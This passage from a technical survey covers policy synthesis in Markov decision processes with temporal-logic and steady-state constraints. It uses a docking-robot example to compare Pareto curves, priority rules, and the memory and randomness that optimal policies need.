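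Sometimes an engineer hopes that the requirements are infeasible. Suppose one component of a system controls another, and the engineer wants to prove that the second works with probability at least r₂ whenever its input satisfies some formula with probability at least r₁. This holds exactly when no policy for the input satisfies the formula with probability at least r₁ and makes the second component work with probability below r₂. Engineers can use such proofs to check a large system one component at a time.

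### Tracing the curve with ordinary MDPs

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) shows how to approximate the curve without a large linear programme. The method takes a weighted sum of the objectives and solves the resulting single-reward MDP. The solution is a point on the curve, and it also gives an upper limit because no policy can have a higher weighted sum.

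The example with three actions shows the steps:

1. Put all the weight on target 1, which gives a₁ at (0.6, 0). Put all the weight on target 2, which gives a₂ at (0, 0.8). Every point on the line between them is achievable, and no point beyond 0.6 on the first axis or 0.8 on the second is.
2. Choose weights for which a₁ and a₂ tie, here 4/7 and 3/7. The best action for these weights is a₃ at (0.5, 0.5), which lies above the line and is a new corner.
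3. Repeat the test for the line from a₂ to a₃ and for the line from a₃ to a₁. No action does better than the ends of either line, so the curve is complete.

On larger problems, the method can stop once the achievable region and the upper limits are close enough. To check a single set of requirements, it looks for weights that prove the requirements infeasible. For the robot with R = 8, the weights 1, 10 and 20 do this, because the requirements score 21 and no policy scores above 20. With R = 7, the requirements score exactly 20 and are a mixture of three corners, with proportions of 0.1 for digging, 0.5 for working (and docking ever more rarely) and 0.4 for shuttling.

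Each weighted problem has a single reward, so standard software can solve it by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the reward obtainable from each state. On a 61,017-state model of three processes that must agree on a value, this method took 0.87 seconds, while a linear programme took 144 seconds. On a version with 181,129 states, the new method took 2.83 seconds and the linear programme ran out of memory. In theory, the number of weightings can be exponential. In these tests, the method needed at most 11 points for a curve with two objectives, but about 60 for one with three.

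Forejt and colleagues covered total rewards and the probabilities of reaching targets or satisfying formulas. *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards* (2020) adds long-run averages to the same framework and reports that its method clearly outperforms existing ones based on linear programming. Křetínský's reduction turns formulas and frequency bounds into long-run averages, so the 2020 method should also work for problems like the robot's.

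### Threshold, priority or weights

The designer has to choose a point on the Pareto curve. One option is to set a threshold, such as P(GF dock) ≥ 0.9. Another is strict priority, also called lexicographic order, which first maximises the satisfaction probability and then maximises reward among the policies that achieve that maximum. The designer can also maximise a weighted sum of the satisfaction probability and the reward. The robot behaves very differently under these rules, even with the same required dock share of 0.2.

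| Rule | P(GF dock) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| P(GF dock) ≥ 0.9, then maximise reward | 0.9 | 7 |
| maximise P(GF dock), then reward | 1 | 6 |
| maximise reward, then P(GF dock) | 0.4 | 12 |
| maximise reward + 9 × P(GF dock) | 0.4 | 12 |
| maximise reward + 11 × P(GF dock) | 1 | 6 |

Giving the formula strict priority requires no number from the designer and always has an answer in terms of probability, but it ignores how much reward is lost. Suppose the quarry has its own dock, but the door to the quarry drops the robot into an inescapable ditch once in a thousand times. With no required dock share, going right satisfies GF dock with probability 0.999 and earns up to 19.98 per step, while going left satisfies it with probability 1 and earns at most 10. Under strict priority, the robot must go left, which roughly halves its reward to avoid a 0.1% risk. That may be the right decision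 if a fall would injure someone, but the robot must go left even if the ditch is harmless. A threshold of 0.99 would allow it to go right every time.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning*, show how much the order of priority matters when several formulas compete. In their example, a robot moves on a grid. If there is room, each move takes it two squares with probability p and one square otherwise. In the smallest grid, its tasks, in order of priority, are to keep returning to four numbered squares, to avoid hazards, and to keep returning to a charger. It can keep returning to the numbered squares with probability 1, but each round of visits carries some risk of landing on a hazard. The probability of avoiding hazards for ever is therefore 0, which is allowed because the first task has priority. On a slightly larger grid, the robot has room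 to avoid the hazards, and all three formulas hold with probability 1.

In a third grid, the robot's main task is to keep returning to both squares of one of two pairs. With p = ½ in the paper's formulas, the robot completes this task with probability 1 and stays safe with probability 0.75 if the task has priority. Giving safety priority raises the probability of safety to 1 but lowers that of the task to 0.5. Voloshin and colleagues also use strict priority, with one formula and a cost. Wagner and colleagues describe this problem as minimising the cost among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

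A weight does take into account how much reward is lost by raising the satisfaction probability, but small changes to the weight can have large effects. In the table above, the robot's satisfaction probability jumps from 0.4 to 1 when the weight passes 10, and at exactly 10 every probability in between is equally good. The docking bonus had the same problem, with a jump at μ = 20.

Hahn and colleagues give a small example with more corners. An agent has two coins that land heads with probabilities 1/12 and 1/4. It can flip both coins up to four times, or set both to heads. Its first aim is that the first coin never shows heads, and its second is that the second coin shows heads at some point. If the agent decides in advance, four flips achieve the first aim with probability 0.71 and the second with probability 0.68. If the first aim has weight *a* and the second has weight 1 − *a*, four flips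 are best for every *a* between about 0.31 and 0.62. Just below 0.31, the agent sets both coins to heads, and the probability of the first aim drops from 0.71 to 0.

If the designer wanted a probability of 0.5 for the first aim, no weight would single out the right policy. With 0.5 as a threshold, the best policy makes four flips about 71% of the time and otherwise sets the coins, and it achieves the second aim with probability 0.78. Weights work better when the best compromise is a corner. In the earlier choice between two targets, if target 2 has a weight of 1, any weight between 0.6 and 5 on target 1 selects a₃.

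Thresholds can reach any point on the curve, but a threshold chosen without knowing the curve may sacrifice a lot of reward for a slightly stricter requirement. In the original example, raising θ from 0.99 to 1 lowers the robot's reward by 0.1. With the second dock and the ditch, the same change lowers it by 9.98. A threshold also provides no incentive to do better than required, even when the improvement would barely reduce the reward. It therefore seems most sensible to compute the curve first and then set the threshold, ideally just before a corner where reward starts to fall faster. Strict priority remains useful for requirements that nobody would relax for any amount of reward, provided the designer checks how much reward is lost by meeting them.

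### When no policy is good enough

If requirements are feasible separately but not together, as with R = 8, the reward gained by lowering θ or ℓ shows how far to lower them. The owner has to make up a shortfall of 1, and can do so by reducing θ by u and ℓ by v as long as 10u + 20v ≥ 1. A linear programme can choose u and v if the owner specifies how much each reduction matters. If a percentage point of either matters equally, the best choice is to lower the required dock share by five points. If a point of dock share matters more than twice as much as a point of θ, it is better to lower θ by ten points. The programme never needs to split the reduction here, because its answer switches from one to the other at a factor of two, as it does with the weighted sums. An owner who wants to reduce both has to set limits on u and v.

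Measuring how much reward is lost as the threshold rises doesn't help when the formula has probability 0 under every policy. Suppose the earlier robot, which risks falling into an inescapable ditch on 1% of its trips to the dock, starts in the workshop. Every positive threshold for GF dock is then infeasible. Strict priority treats all policies as equally good for the formula and maximises reward, so the robot works and never docks. A weighted sum does the same, whatever the weight. Under both methods, reaching the dock a hundred times before falling counts no more than never trying, though it is surely better.

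Guo and Zavlanos (2017), in *Probabilistic Motion Planning under Temporal Tasks and Soft Constraints*, consider product MDPs with and without an accepting end component. When one exists, they minimise the average cost while keeping the risk of violating the formula below a chosen bound, which is the same as requiring P(φ) ≥ θ. They use two linked linear programmes, one for reaching the component and one for behaviour inside it. When none exists, they treat the formula as a soft constraint and minimise how often the system enters bad states. Their method also lets the system recover from a bad state and continue the task.

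For example, suppose the robot can climb out of the ditch in one step and return to the workshop. The formula is now GF dock ∧ G ¬ditch, "keep returning to the dock and never fall in", which still has probability 0. If the robot still needs a dock share of 0.2, it has to set out on 20.2% of its steps, because one trip in a hundred fails. It then spends at least about 0.2% of its time in the ditch, or one step in 495, and its best reward is 5.96 instead of the 6 it could earn on a safe road. Halving the required dock share would also halve the time in the ditch, so the owner again faces a trade-off.

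This kind of solution replaces a requirement about whole runs with one about frequency. Almost every run still violates the formula, however rare the falls are. That is acceptable if a fall only scratches a wheel and causes a short delay, but not if one fall destroys the robot.

Guo and Zavlanos mention several alternatives from earlier work. For deterministic systems, one method looks for the plan that least violates a set of safety rules. For MDPs, another delays failure. In the inescapable-ditch example, the robot falls in on its hundredth trip on average, so making one trip every hundred steps instead of every ten raises the expected time before it falls from about 1,000 to about 10,000 steps. A third method changes the formula itself to raise its probability, but it works only for co-safe formulas and doesn't account for cost.

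*Optimal Probabilistic Motion Planning with Potential Infeasible LTL Constraints* (2020) relaxes the product MDP instead. The relaxed product also contains moves that break the specification, each with a violation cost, so the robot can revise its plan when it can't follow the task strictly. If the coffee room in the earlier example is locked, the robot could skip it, incur the violation cost and continue with its next visit to the office. The designer still has to decide how a skipped visit compares with a longer journey or a higher risk, which brings back the problem of choosing weights.

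## How much randomness and memory does the policy need?

With θ = 0.9 and a required dock share of 0.2, the robot can earn its best average reward of 7 without memory. It goes left with probability 0.9, and whenever it is in the workshop it leaves with probability 2/7. But an engineer may not want a robot that acts at random, or may have room only for a table with one action per state. The best reward then depends on how much randomness and memory the policy may use.

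| Random choices | Memory | Best reward | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 7 | the memoryless policy above is already optimal |
| yes | no | 7 | left with probability 0.9, leave the workshop with probability 2/7 |
| no | yes | 6 | go left, then repeat: work three times, visit the dock |
| no | no | 0 | go left and shuttle |

Without random choices the robot always produces the same run, because nothing in its surroundings is random. That run has to satisfy GF dock, so the robot can never use the quarry. If the left-hand door stuck half the time, a deterministic policy with memory could use the door as a source of randomness. After four failed attempts, which happen on one run in 16, the robot could go right instead, raising its reward from 6 to 6.625.

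### One random choice per constraint

A policy needs neither random choices nor memory to maximise a single reward in an ordinary MDP, or to visit one set of states infinitely often. A constraint on discounted cost makes random choices necessary but not memory, as the argument from occupation measures showed. With γ = 0.9 and a cost limit of 8, the robot that started in the workshop earned 57.8 by leaving with probability 5/18. Its only deterministic memoryless options are to work for ever, which costs 10, and to shuttle for ever, which costs about 5.3 and earns nothing.

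A mixture policy, which draws one of several policies at the start and follows it for the whole run, also solves this problem. Suppose the robot works forever on 57.8% of runs and only shuttles on the others. Its expected cost is 8 and its expected reward is 57.8, as before, but no single run looks like a run of the memoryless policy.

The number of random choices can be small. Atia and colleagues cite a 1989 result by Ross for average reward in unichain MDPs, where all runs under any one deterministic memoryless policy end up in the same group of states. With n constraints, some optimal policy gives positive probability to at most n more state-action pairs than there are states. This is because a corner of a linear programme's feasible region has no more non-zero unknowns than the programme has constraints, not counting the bounds at zero. The robot's MDP isn't unichain, but it fits the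 same pattern, with two constraints and random choices in two places, the hall and the workshop.

### One remembered bit

Křetínský gives a two-state example in which randomness without memory isn't enough. The process can stay in the starting state or move to the other one, from which it can't return. It has to spend half its time in each. Under a memoryless policy that moves with probability β per step, the process is still in the starting state after n steps with probability (1 − β)ⁿ. This probability tends to zero for any β above zero, so the starting state's long-run share of time is 0 unless β is zero, when it is 1.

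One bit of memory solves the problem. The policy tosses a fair coin at the start, remembers the result and, depending on that result, either stays for ever or moves. In the linear programme from earlier, the bit records whether the policy has already committed to a MEC.

Wagner and colleagues found the same difficulty in a problem with no frequency bound. An agent can wait or take an action that leads permanently to a target or a hazard, with probability ½ each. It must maximise its probability of reaching the target while avoiding the hazard for ever with probability at least 0.9. The optimum is to act on exactly 20% of runs, for example by choosing at the start to act at once with probability 0.2 and otherwise wait for ever. The agent then reaches the target and the hazard with probability 0.1 each. Any memoryless policy that ever acts will eventually act on almost every run, so it reaches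 the hazard with probability ½.

Waiting for ever helps the agent avoid the hazard, so the optimal policy may have to wait for ever on some runs and leave on others. If the agent instead had two targets to reach, each with a required probability, waiting for ever would help with neither, and it would lose nothing by leaving. This is why memoryless policies with random choices are enough for such problems, as Etessami and colleagues proved.

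### Two places to keep visiting

Mixtures of deterministic memoryless policies are enough for reach-avoid problems and for average reward with a constraint, but Wagner and colleagues show that they can fail when the agent has to visit two places infinitely often. In their example, the agent chooses between two places at a junction and returns to the junction after each visit. A deterministic memoryless policy always makes the same choice, so it visits only one of the places. If the constraint requires infinitely many visits to the second place with probability q, a mixture of such policies can visit the first place infinitely often with probability at most 1 − q. An agent that alternates, or tosses a coin each time it reaches the junction, visits both places infinitely often with probability 1.

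The two difficulties can occur together. Suppose the waiting agent waits at a charger, and acting successfully takes it to a junction between a dock and a second charger. It must keep returning to a charger with probability at least 0.9 and, subject to that, maximise the probability that it keeps returning to the dock. The optimal policy acts on 20% of runs and, if it reaches the junction, visits both the dock and the second charger for ever, which gives a probability of 0.1. The best mixture of deterministic memoryless policies achieves only 0.05, because on each run it has to give up either the dock or the second charger. A single memoryless policy that meets the constraint has no chance of reaching the dock.

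For problems with one such objective and one such constraint, Wagner and colleagues prove that either of these kinds of policy is always enough:

- a mixture of two memoryless policies that may choose at random,
- a mixture of two deterministic policies that look at the current state and one extra bit.

The proof uses the collapsed MDP from earlier, in which the policy either leaves a MEC by one of its exits or moves to a final state, which represents staying in the MEC forever. Each deterministic memoryless policy in this MDP gives a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of satisfying the objective and the constraint. There are finitely many such points, and mixing the policies gives every point in their convex hull, which is a polygon. The best point that meets the constraint lies on an edge of the polygon, so it is a mixture of at most two corners.

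The construction then converts each of the two policies into a policy for the original MDP. When the collapsed policy takes an exit, the new one moves the agent randomly through the MEC until it reaches that exit. When the collapsed policy stays, the new one picks randomly among the MEC's own actions for ever, so the agent keeps visiting every state in the MEC. The deterministic version replaces the random movement with shortest paths. The extra bit records which of the two sets the agent visited last, so that the agent can head for the other.

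Wagner and colleagues also compare policy classes across several problems with one objective and one constraint:

| Problem | Memoryless policy with random choices | Mixture of deterministic memoryless policies |
|---|---|---|
| discounted reward and cost | always enough | always enough |
| reaching two permanent targets | always enough | always enough |
| long-run average reward and cost | can fail | always enough |
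| reaching a target, avoiding a hazard | can fail | always enough |
| visiting two sets infinitely often | can fail | can fail |

A mixture of two policies needs one bit of memory to record which policy it drew. So even in the last row, an agent needs one bit if it may choose at random and two if it may toss a coin only at the start. Wagner and colleagues leave problems with several constraints to future work.

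### Memory that comes with the formula

For a more complicated formula, "memoryless" usually means memoryless in the product MDP, so the policy still has to remember the automaton's state, such as which room comes next in the office and coffee-room example. For long formulas, this can take far more memory than the one or two bits needed for the constraints.

Xuan and Wang's co-safe formulas show how the two kinds of memory work together. Suppose a drone should photograph a site and must return to base with probability at least 0.9. If it visits the site, it always gets the photograph but returns only 80% of the time, whereas it always returns if it skips the site. It should visit the site on half of its runs, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9. At a crossroads on both the outward and return routes, the drone must act differently depending on whether it already has the photograph, which the automaton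 records. Once it has the photograph, only the return matters, so it can follow a deterministic memoryless policy for that formula alone. This is why Xuan and Wang can build an optimal policy by switching between memoryless policies for the separate formulas.

### Why steady-state equations can give the wrong policy

A separate line of work looks for memoryless policies that meet steady-state constraints, even where a policy with memory would do better. The obvious method is to solve the balance equations for the long-run frequency of each state-action pair, then divide by the state's frequency to get action probabilities. This is reliable if all runs settle in the same recurrent class, a set of states that the process keeps revisiting and never leaves. If there are several recurrent classes, as in the earlier example with two traps, the balance equations don't determine what fraction of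 runs ends up in each.

Křetínský's programme corrects the shares by adding the expected number of times each action occurs before the process settles, but this doesn't ensure that a memoryless policy can achieve them. In an example from Atia and colleagues, half of the runs start in state A and half in state B, and the process can stay in either state or cross to the other. In one solution of the programme, a sixth of all runs cross from A to B and then stay, so the shares are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. But in any state with a positive long-run share, the standard rule computes the policy by dividing only the long-run frequencies, ignoring the crossings. Those frequencies are all on "stay", so the policy never crosses and the shares are 1/2 and 1/2.

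The solution is correct for a policy that remembers whether it has settled. The error comes from reading it as a memoryless policy. In Křetínský's two-state example, the same rule would choose "stay" in the starting state with probability 1, so the policy would never reach the other state, where it should spend half the time.

### Restricting the policies to make the equations reliable

Akshay and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by assuming an ergodic MDP, which let them decide in polynomial time whether a target distribution is achievable. In 2019, Alvaro Velasquez dropped that assumption and instead required the policy to keep returning to every state. He also allowed ranges of shares instead of exact targets. Neither method can handle the robot, because no policy returns to the hall.

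Atia and colleagues allow states that the process leaves for good. Their method first finds the terminal components, which are groups of connected states that no available action can leave. The robot has two, the workshop with the dock, and the quarry. Policies may settle only in terminal components and must have some chance of reaching each of them. Atia and colleagues consider three classes of memoryless policy, from the most to the least restricted:

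- Edge-preserving policies use every action in every terminal component with positive probability.
- Class-preserving policies may drop actions, but they keep visiting every state of each terminal component.
- Policies that are class-preserving up to unichain may also abandon states, as long as each terminal component still has exactly one recurrent class.

These conditions make the division rule reliable because the travel-phase equations fix the probability of ending in each terminal component, and a single recurrent class leaves only one way to divide the time inside it. The robot's optimal policy meets all three conditions, since it uses both sides of the hall and all three actions in the workshop and dock. An edge-preserving policy also keeps visiting the dock on every run that goes left, so those runs satisfy GF dock without a separate constraint.

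For edge-preserving policies, the linear programme only needs a small positive minimum on each frequency in a terminal component. For class-preserving policies, it needs extra "flow" unknowns to check that all the states stay connected. For the widest class, Atia and colleagues solve the programme without either condition and check which actions the solution uses. If those actions don't connect the states in some component, the method finds a group of states that cannot reach the rest, requires some flow out of that group and solves the programme again. The procedure always stops, but the policy it finds may not be the best in the class.

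### What happened on the frozen islands

Atia and colleagues tested the methods on a grid of three icy islands. An agent starts on the large island and moves to one of two small ones, from which it can't return. On ice it slips sideways on 10% of its moves. It earns a reward of 1 for each step at a fishing site, and the constraints include spending at least 25% of the time at the log sites of each small island. These percentages are averaged over all runs, so the agent has to go to each small island in some of its runs.

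| Method | Predicted reward | Actual reward | Share at log sites, islands 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to unichain | 0.3621 | 0.3621 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| class-preserving | 0.3605 | 0.3605 | 0.26 and 0.25 |
| edge-preserving | 0.3547 | 0.3547 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Kallenberg's programme | 0.3621 | 0.3278 | 0.17 and 0.36 |
| discounted, γ = 0.9999 | 0.3617 | 0.5530 | 0.18 and 0.15 |

Kallenberg's programme, an earlier method for MDPs with several recurrent classes, predicted the right shares, but its memoryless policy sent the wrong proportion of runs to each island. The discounted policy earned more than the others only because it broke the long-run constraints. It met them in discounted time, which gives more weight to early visits to the logs, and then spent more time fishing in the long run. With γ = 0.999 it earned 0.9061 and spent almost no time at the logs. Raising γ reduced the error,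 but even at 0.9999 the shares were far too low.

Steady-state constraints can't require visits to states that the agent leaves for good, so Atia and colleagues bound the expected number of visits instead. In one test, the agent had to make at least 10 visits to tool sites, 12 to fuel sites and 15 to supply sites before leaving the large island. All three of their methods produced policies that met these bounds. The policy from Kallenberg's programme averaged fewer than 6 visits to each kind of site, although the programme's solution specified at least 15.

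### What these restrictions cost

A second test seems to show a large difference between the policy classes. An agent collects tolls in one of three cities. In each city, a road joins every pair of counties, but only the road between one neighbouring pair pays. Under the least restricted policy, the agent drives back and forth on that road. Under a class-preserving policy, it also has to visit the other counties, and under an edge-preserving policy, it has to use every road. Atia and colleagues report that the loss from visiting every county grows linearly with the size of the cities, while the loss from using every road grows quadratically.

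Much of this loss appears to come from the programme's minimum frequency, which was 10⁻⁴ in the experiments. With 25 counties per city there are 1,794 unpaid one-way roads, so the minimum forces the policy to spend about 18% of its time on them. A smaller minimum would reduce the loss. In general, if some edge-preserving policy meets the constraints, mixing a tiny share of its frequencies into those of the best policy in the widest class gives another edge-preserving policy that earns almost as much as the best one. Requiring the policy to be edge-preserving therefore matters mainly when a constraint forbids a state or action altogether, since an edge-preserving policy can't obey such a constraint in a terminal component.

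The requirement to settle in terminal components can reduce the reward much more. If the quarry had an exit to the workshop, it would no longer be a terminal component, so under this requirement the robot would have to leave it eventually and could earn at most 6. The extra option lowers the best reward that these methods can find, even though the old policy, which never uses the exit, still earns 7 and is still memoryless. A method based on MECs doesn't have this problem because a MEC may have exits that the policy never takes.

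The average times for a single linear programme on the island problem, in seconds, were:

| Grid | Edge-preserving | Class-preserving | Neither condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 0.0017 | 0.038 | 0.0018 |
| 64 × 64 | 0.12 | 20.3 | 0.16 |
| 128 × 128 | 20.3 | 934 | 5.4 |

The widest class of policies may require solving several programmes, but this took little time in these tests. On a 20 × 20 grid with slower software, the full procedure took 12.6 seconds, compared with 8.0 for edge-preserving policies and 431 for class-preserving ones. The flow conditions therefore seem rarely worth the computing time.

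Krass and Vrieze (2002) offer an older alternative that needs one bit of memory. The agent starts with one policy and decides at random at each step whether to switch permanently to another. Atia and colleagues object that this needs a marker outside the MDP to record the switch, that it works only when every state has an exact target frequency, and that the switch may never happen. Křetínský's policies also use such a marker but allow ranges of frequencies. One bit is a negligible amount of memory for a computer-controlled robot, so giving up reward to avoid it seems hard to justify. However, a memoryless policy is easier to inspect, and it can restart after a power cut because it has no stored memory to lose.

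### Ruling out random choices as well

Velasquez and colleagues look for deterministic policies that satisfy both a formula and steady-state constraints. Their policies choose one action for each pair of a state and an automaton state, so the automaton is their only memory. Each action a available in a pair has an unknown π(a) that must be 0 or 1, and exactly one action per pair has the value 1. The constraint x(a) ≤ π(a), where x(a) is the frequency of a, then forces the frequency of every other action to zero. Further unknowns describe a flow from the starting state along the chosen actions. A pair that receives no flow must have frequency zero, so the programme cannot assign time to pairs that the policy never reaches.

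This is the integer linear programme that MULTIGAIN 2.0 uses for deterministic policies, and its difficulty fits Feinberg's NP-hardness result.

Velasquez and colleagues also require all runs to settle in the same recurrent class of the original MDP, although the product may have several. In their example, an agent on a slippery three-by-three grid must fetch a tool before entering a dangerous cell and spend at least 75% of its time at home. If it slips into the dangerous cell before fetching the tool, the automaton enters a rejecting trap, but the agent keeps moving the same way. The product therefore has an accepting and a rejecting class in which the agent moves identically. The equations don't determine how runs divide between the two classes, but summing the frequencies over the automaton states gives the correct share of time at home, 76%.

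For the same reason, the programme can't enforce a chosen satisfaction probability θ. It requires only that accepting states have some positive frequency. In the grid example, the policy satisfies the formula with a positive but unspecified probability. Křetínský's programme can enforce θ because it also tracks the probability of reaching each MEC.

A stricter specification can raise the reward of the best deterministic policy, because its automaton may supply more useful memory. For the robot with GF dock and a dock share of at least 0.2, the automaton records nothing useful in the workshop, so the best deterministic policy only shuttles and earns 0. Adding the rule G(dock → XX ¬dock) raises the best reward to 10/3. The automaton for this rule must record whether the robot has just come back from the dock, and the policy can use that to alternate between one step of work and one trip. A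 designer who wants deterministic behaviour can also add memory deliberately. A counter that goes up to three would let the robot earn 6.

Velasquez and colleagues measured the time on random grids with eight specifications and 100 instances of each. Average times were at most 2.3 seconds on 4 × 4 grids and ranged from 1.4 to 339 seconds on 16 × 16 grids. Times for the same specification varied widely, with a standard deviation of 205 seconds in the slowest case. The edge-preserving programme took 0.0017 seconds on a 16 × 16 grid, but it had no formula to satisfy.

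In one 8 × 8 example, the agent had to visit labels repeatedly in a fixed order and spend at least 1% of its time in each of four regions. The solution is a fixed tour that spends one of every 34 steps in each region. Such a tour is easy to check by eye, which is an advantage of deterministic policies.

### A coin instead of a long count

A deterministic policy can need a lot of memory even for a simple task. *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games* (Dantam and Mayr, 2026) studies the probability that a run satisfies a parity condition and has a long-run average reward strictly above zero. A parity condition gives each state a number, called its colour, and requires the highest colour that occurs infinitely often to be even. GF dock becomes a parity condition if the dock has colour 2 and all other states have colour 1. Any LTL formula can be written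 as a parity condition on a suitable product.

They prove that in MDPs some memoryless policy with random choices maximises this probability, while deterministic policies can need exponentially many memory states. For example, suppose the robot must keep visiting the dock and average strictly more than 9 on the same run. Subtracting 9 from every reward turns this into an average strictly above zero. A deterministic robot that works n times between trips averages 10n/(n + 2), so it has to count to at least 19. A robot that chooses at random can meet both requirements without counting if its probability of leaving the workshop is small enough.

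| Required average | Steps of work to count between trips | Leaving probability that works without memory |
|---|---|---|
| above 9 | 19 | 1/20 |
| above 9.9 | 199 | 1/200 |
| above 9.99 | 1,999 | 1/2,000 |

Each extra digit in the threshold multiplies the count by about ten, so the memory grows exponentially with the number of digits. The random policy has to store a smaller probability with each extra digit, but it needs no memory of the run.

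Unlike in Křetínský's two-state example, the policy here doesn't need to toss a coin at the start and remember the result. There is only one probability to maximise, so the policy doesn't have to divide its runs between different plans in fixed proportions. The strict inequality is also essential, because if the robot had to average at least 10 while still visiting the dock for ever, no finite amount of memory would be enough.

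Random choices cannot completely replace memory when the agent faces an opponent. Dantam and Mayr prove that in two-player games with the same objective, an optimal policy may need as many memory states as there are even colours, but never more. This is far fewer than the exponential number deterministic policies can need even without an opponent.

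## When can the best reward be approached but not reached?

Suppose the robot must visit the dock infinitely often with probability 1, but its owner sets no minimum dock share. The best average reward is 10, but a robot with finite memory can only come close to it. Each dock visit loses two steps of reward, so such a robot can always raise its average by visiting less often, as long as it never stops visiting.

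A memoryless robot in the workshop chooses only the probability η of leaving at each step. Its average reward is 10(1 − η)/(1 + η).

| Leaving probability η | Average reward | Average steps from one dock visit to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.18 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 9.80 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 9.98 | 1,001 |
| 0 | 10 | the robot never docks |

The reward rises smoothly to 10 as η falls to zero, but the satisfaction probability is 1 for every positive η and drops to 0 at η = 0. The robot can therefore always improve on a positive η by using a smaller positive one.

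More memory can bring the average reward closer to 10, but no finite amount is enough to reach it. A finite-memory policy turns the MDP into a process with finitely many combinations of state and memory, and any combination that keeps recurring has a positive long-run frequency. A robot that keeps returning to the dock therefore docks with some long-run frequency f above zero, and its average reward is 10(1 − 2f), which is less than 10. By the earlier counts of working steps, a deterministic robot needs about ten times as much memory for each extra 9 in its average (9.9, 9.99 and so on).

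Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, proves a similar result for games in which a group of agents must satisfy a formula and keep their average payoff above a threshold, whatever the other agents do. Finite memory is enough for every threshold strictly below the best value. The memory needed can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator, even for a fixed game and formula.

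With unbounded memory, the robot can earn exactly 10 by docking less and less often, for example at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, counting the hall as step 0. Dantam and Mayr call this kind of behaviour "pathological", which is why they require an average strictly above the threshold.

Some recurring tasks have no such gap. In one of Najib's examples, two robots carry pallets from two loading bays, and both bays need service infinitely often. A delivery earns 4 points for the production line behind that bay, and a failed attempt takes 1 point from each line. Other traffic can block the aisle before each delivery. Alternating between the bays guarantees both lines an average of 1/3, and one bit of memory is enough to do this. No policy can guarantee both lines more. The visits that the formula requires also earn the points, so postponing them would not increase the reward.

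Bounds on time shares alone don't create a gap either. Suppose the robot can also charge at the dock, and must spend half its time there on average. Without a formula to satisfy, it can toss a coin and either work for ever or charge for ever, which gives the maximum average reward of 5. If GF dock must also hold with probability 1, the robot has to keep returning to the dock even in the runs where it works, and with finite memory it earns less than 5.

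### A leaving probability that shrinks with time

Křetínský's example of the same conflict has no rewards. A process can stay in state s or make a detour to state t, from which it returns at once. It must visit t infinitely often with probability 1, and its long-run share of time in s must be exactly 1. Křetínský solves this with a policy that makes the detour with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the history.

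To see that the detours never stop, take any step m. The probability that the process makes no detour from step m to step N is

(1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/(m + 1)) … (1 − 1/N) = (m − 1)/N,

because each factor cancels part of the next. This tends to zero as N grows, so another detour follows with probability 1, however late m is. At the same time, the expected number of detours in the first N steps is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is only about 14 for a million steps. The share of time in t therefore tends to zero.

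The probability of a detour must not shrink much faster than 1/n. If it were 1/n², the same calculation would give a probability of (m − 1)/m that no detour happens from step m on, so a process in s at step 100 would have a 99% chance of never visiting t again.

This policy needs to track only the number of steps taken, not what happened during them. But that number grows without limit, so the policy still needs unbounded memory.

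### Accepting a small error

An engineer who wants finite memory has to accept slightly less than the optimum. To allow for this, Křetínský defines δ-satisfaction, which widens each permitted range of time shares by δ at both ends and lowers the reward threshold from R to R − δ. The temporal-logic formula must still hold with probability at least θ.

In the two-state example, a memoryless policy can then make the detour with a small fixed probability. The preprint and Křetínský's conference version both give this probability as 1/δ, which must be a mistake, since 1/δ is greater than 1 for any δ below 1. A probability of δ works, because the process then spends a share 1/(1 + δ) of its time in s, which is more than 1 − δ.

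Křetínský proves that whenever some policy meets a specification exactly, a finite-memory policy δ-satisfies it for every positive δ. Besides the automaton's state, this policy needs only the bit that records whether it has committed to a MEC. After committing, it follows a memoryless policy whose action frequencies differ from the ideal ones by at most ε. These errors can add up over all actions, so he sets

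ε = δ / (automaton states × actions × largest reward).

For the robot, with two automaton states, six actions, a largest reward of 20 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.0004. The robot would then dock at most once in 4,800 steps, although docking once in 200 steps would keep it within 0.1 of the optimum. The formula therefore makes ε much smaller than necessary, but this does little harm here because a memoryless robot can use a tiny leaving probability as easily as a larger one.

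The definition uses the same δ for time shares and rewards, which have different scales. An error of 0.1 is 1% of the robot's reward, but it would halve a required dock share of 0.2. A designer should therefore choose units of reward that suit δ, or set a separate tolerance for each bound.

### Visits too rare to be useful

A robot whose visits become ever rarer satisfies the formula but may not serve its purpose. If each step takes a minute, a robot that docks at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on makes ten visits on its first day. Its twentieth visit comes after two years, and its twenty-first after four. If an engineer inspects the robot at the dock, the visits soon become too rare to be useful. The near-optimal finite-memory policies are better because their visits keep a steady average frequency, but the specification doesn't set that frequency.

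Křetínský makes this choice explicit by adding a minimum visit frequency to the linear programme. If the robot must dock at least once every 100 steps on average, its best reward is 9.8. It can earn this by working 98 times, leaving and returning, so the optimum no longer needs unbounded memory.

With several accepting components, it matters whether the minimum applies overall or to each component. Suppose the hall has one door, which leads to the workshop or the quarry with probability ½ each. The quarry has its own dock, with the same two-step trip. A dock visit lowers the reward by 20 in the workshop and by 40 in the quarry.

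| Minimum of one visit per 100 steps | Workshop runs | Quarry runs | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall | dock 2% of the time | dock ever more rarely | 14.8 |
| in each component | dock 1% of the time | dock 1% of the time | 14.7 |

No finite-memory policy reaches 14.8 with the overall minimum. The separate minimums maintain visits to both places, so a finite-memory policy can reach the optimum, which is only 0.1 per step lower.

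Both versions count time spent at the dock rather than the number of arrivals. If the robot can stay there and charge, it can meet a 1% minimum by working for 99 steps and charging for one, then working for 198 and charging for two, and so on. The share of time spent travelling tends to zero, so the average reward tends to 9.9, and the gaps between visits again grow without limit. A minimum frequency for the action "leave" rules out this strategy and is just as easy to add to the linear programme.

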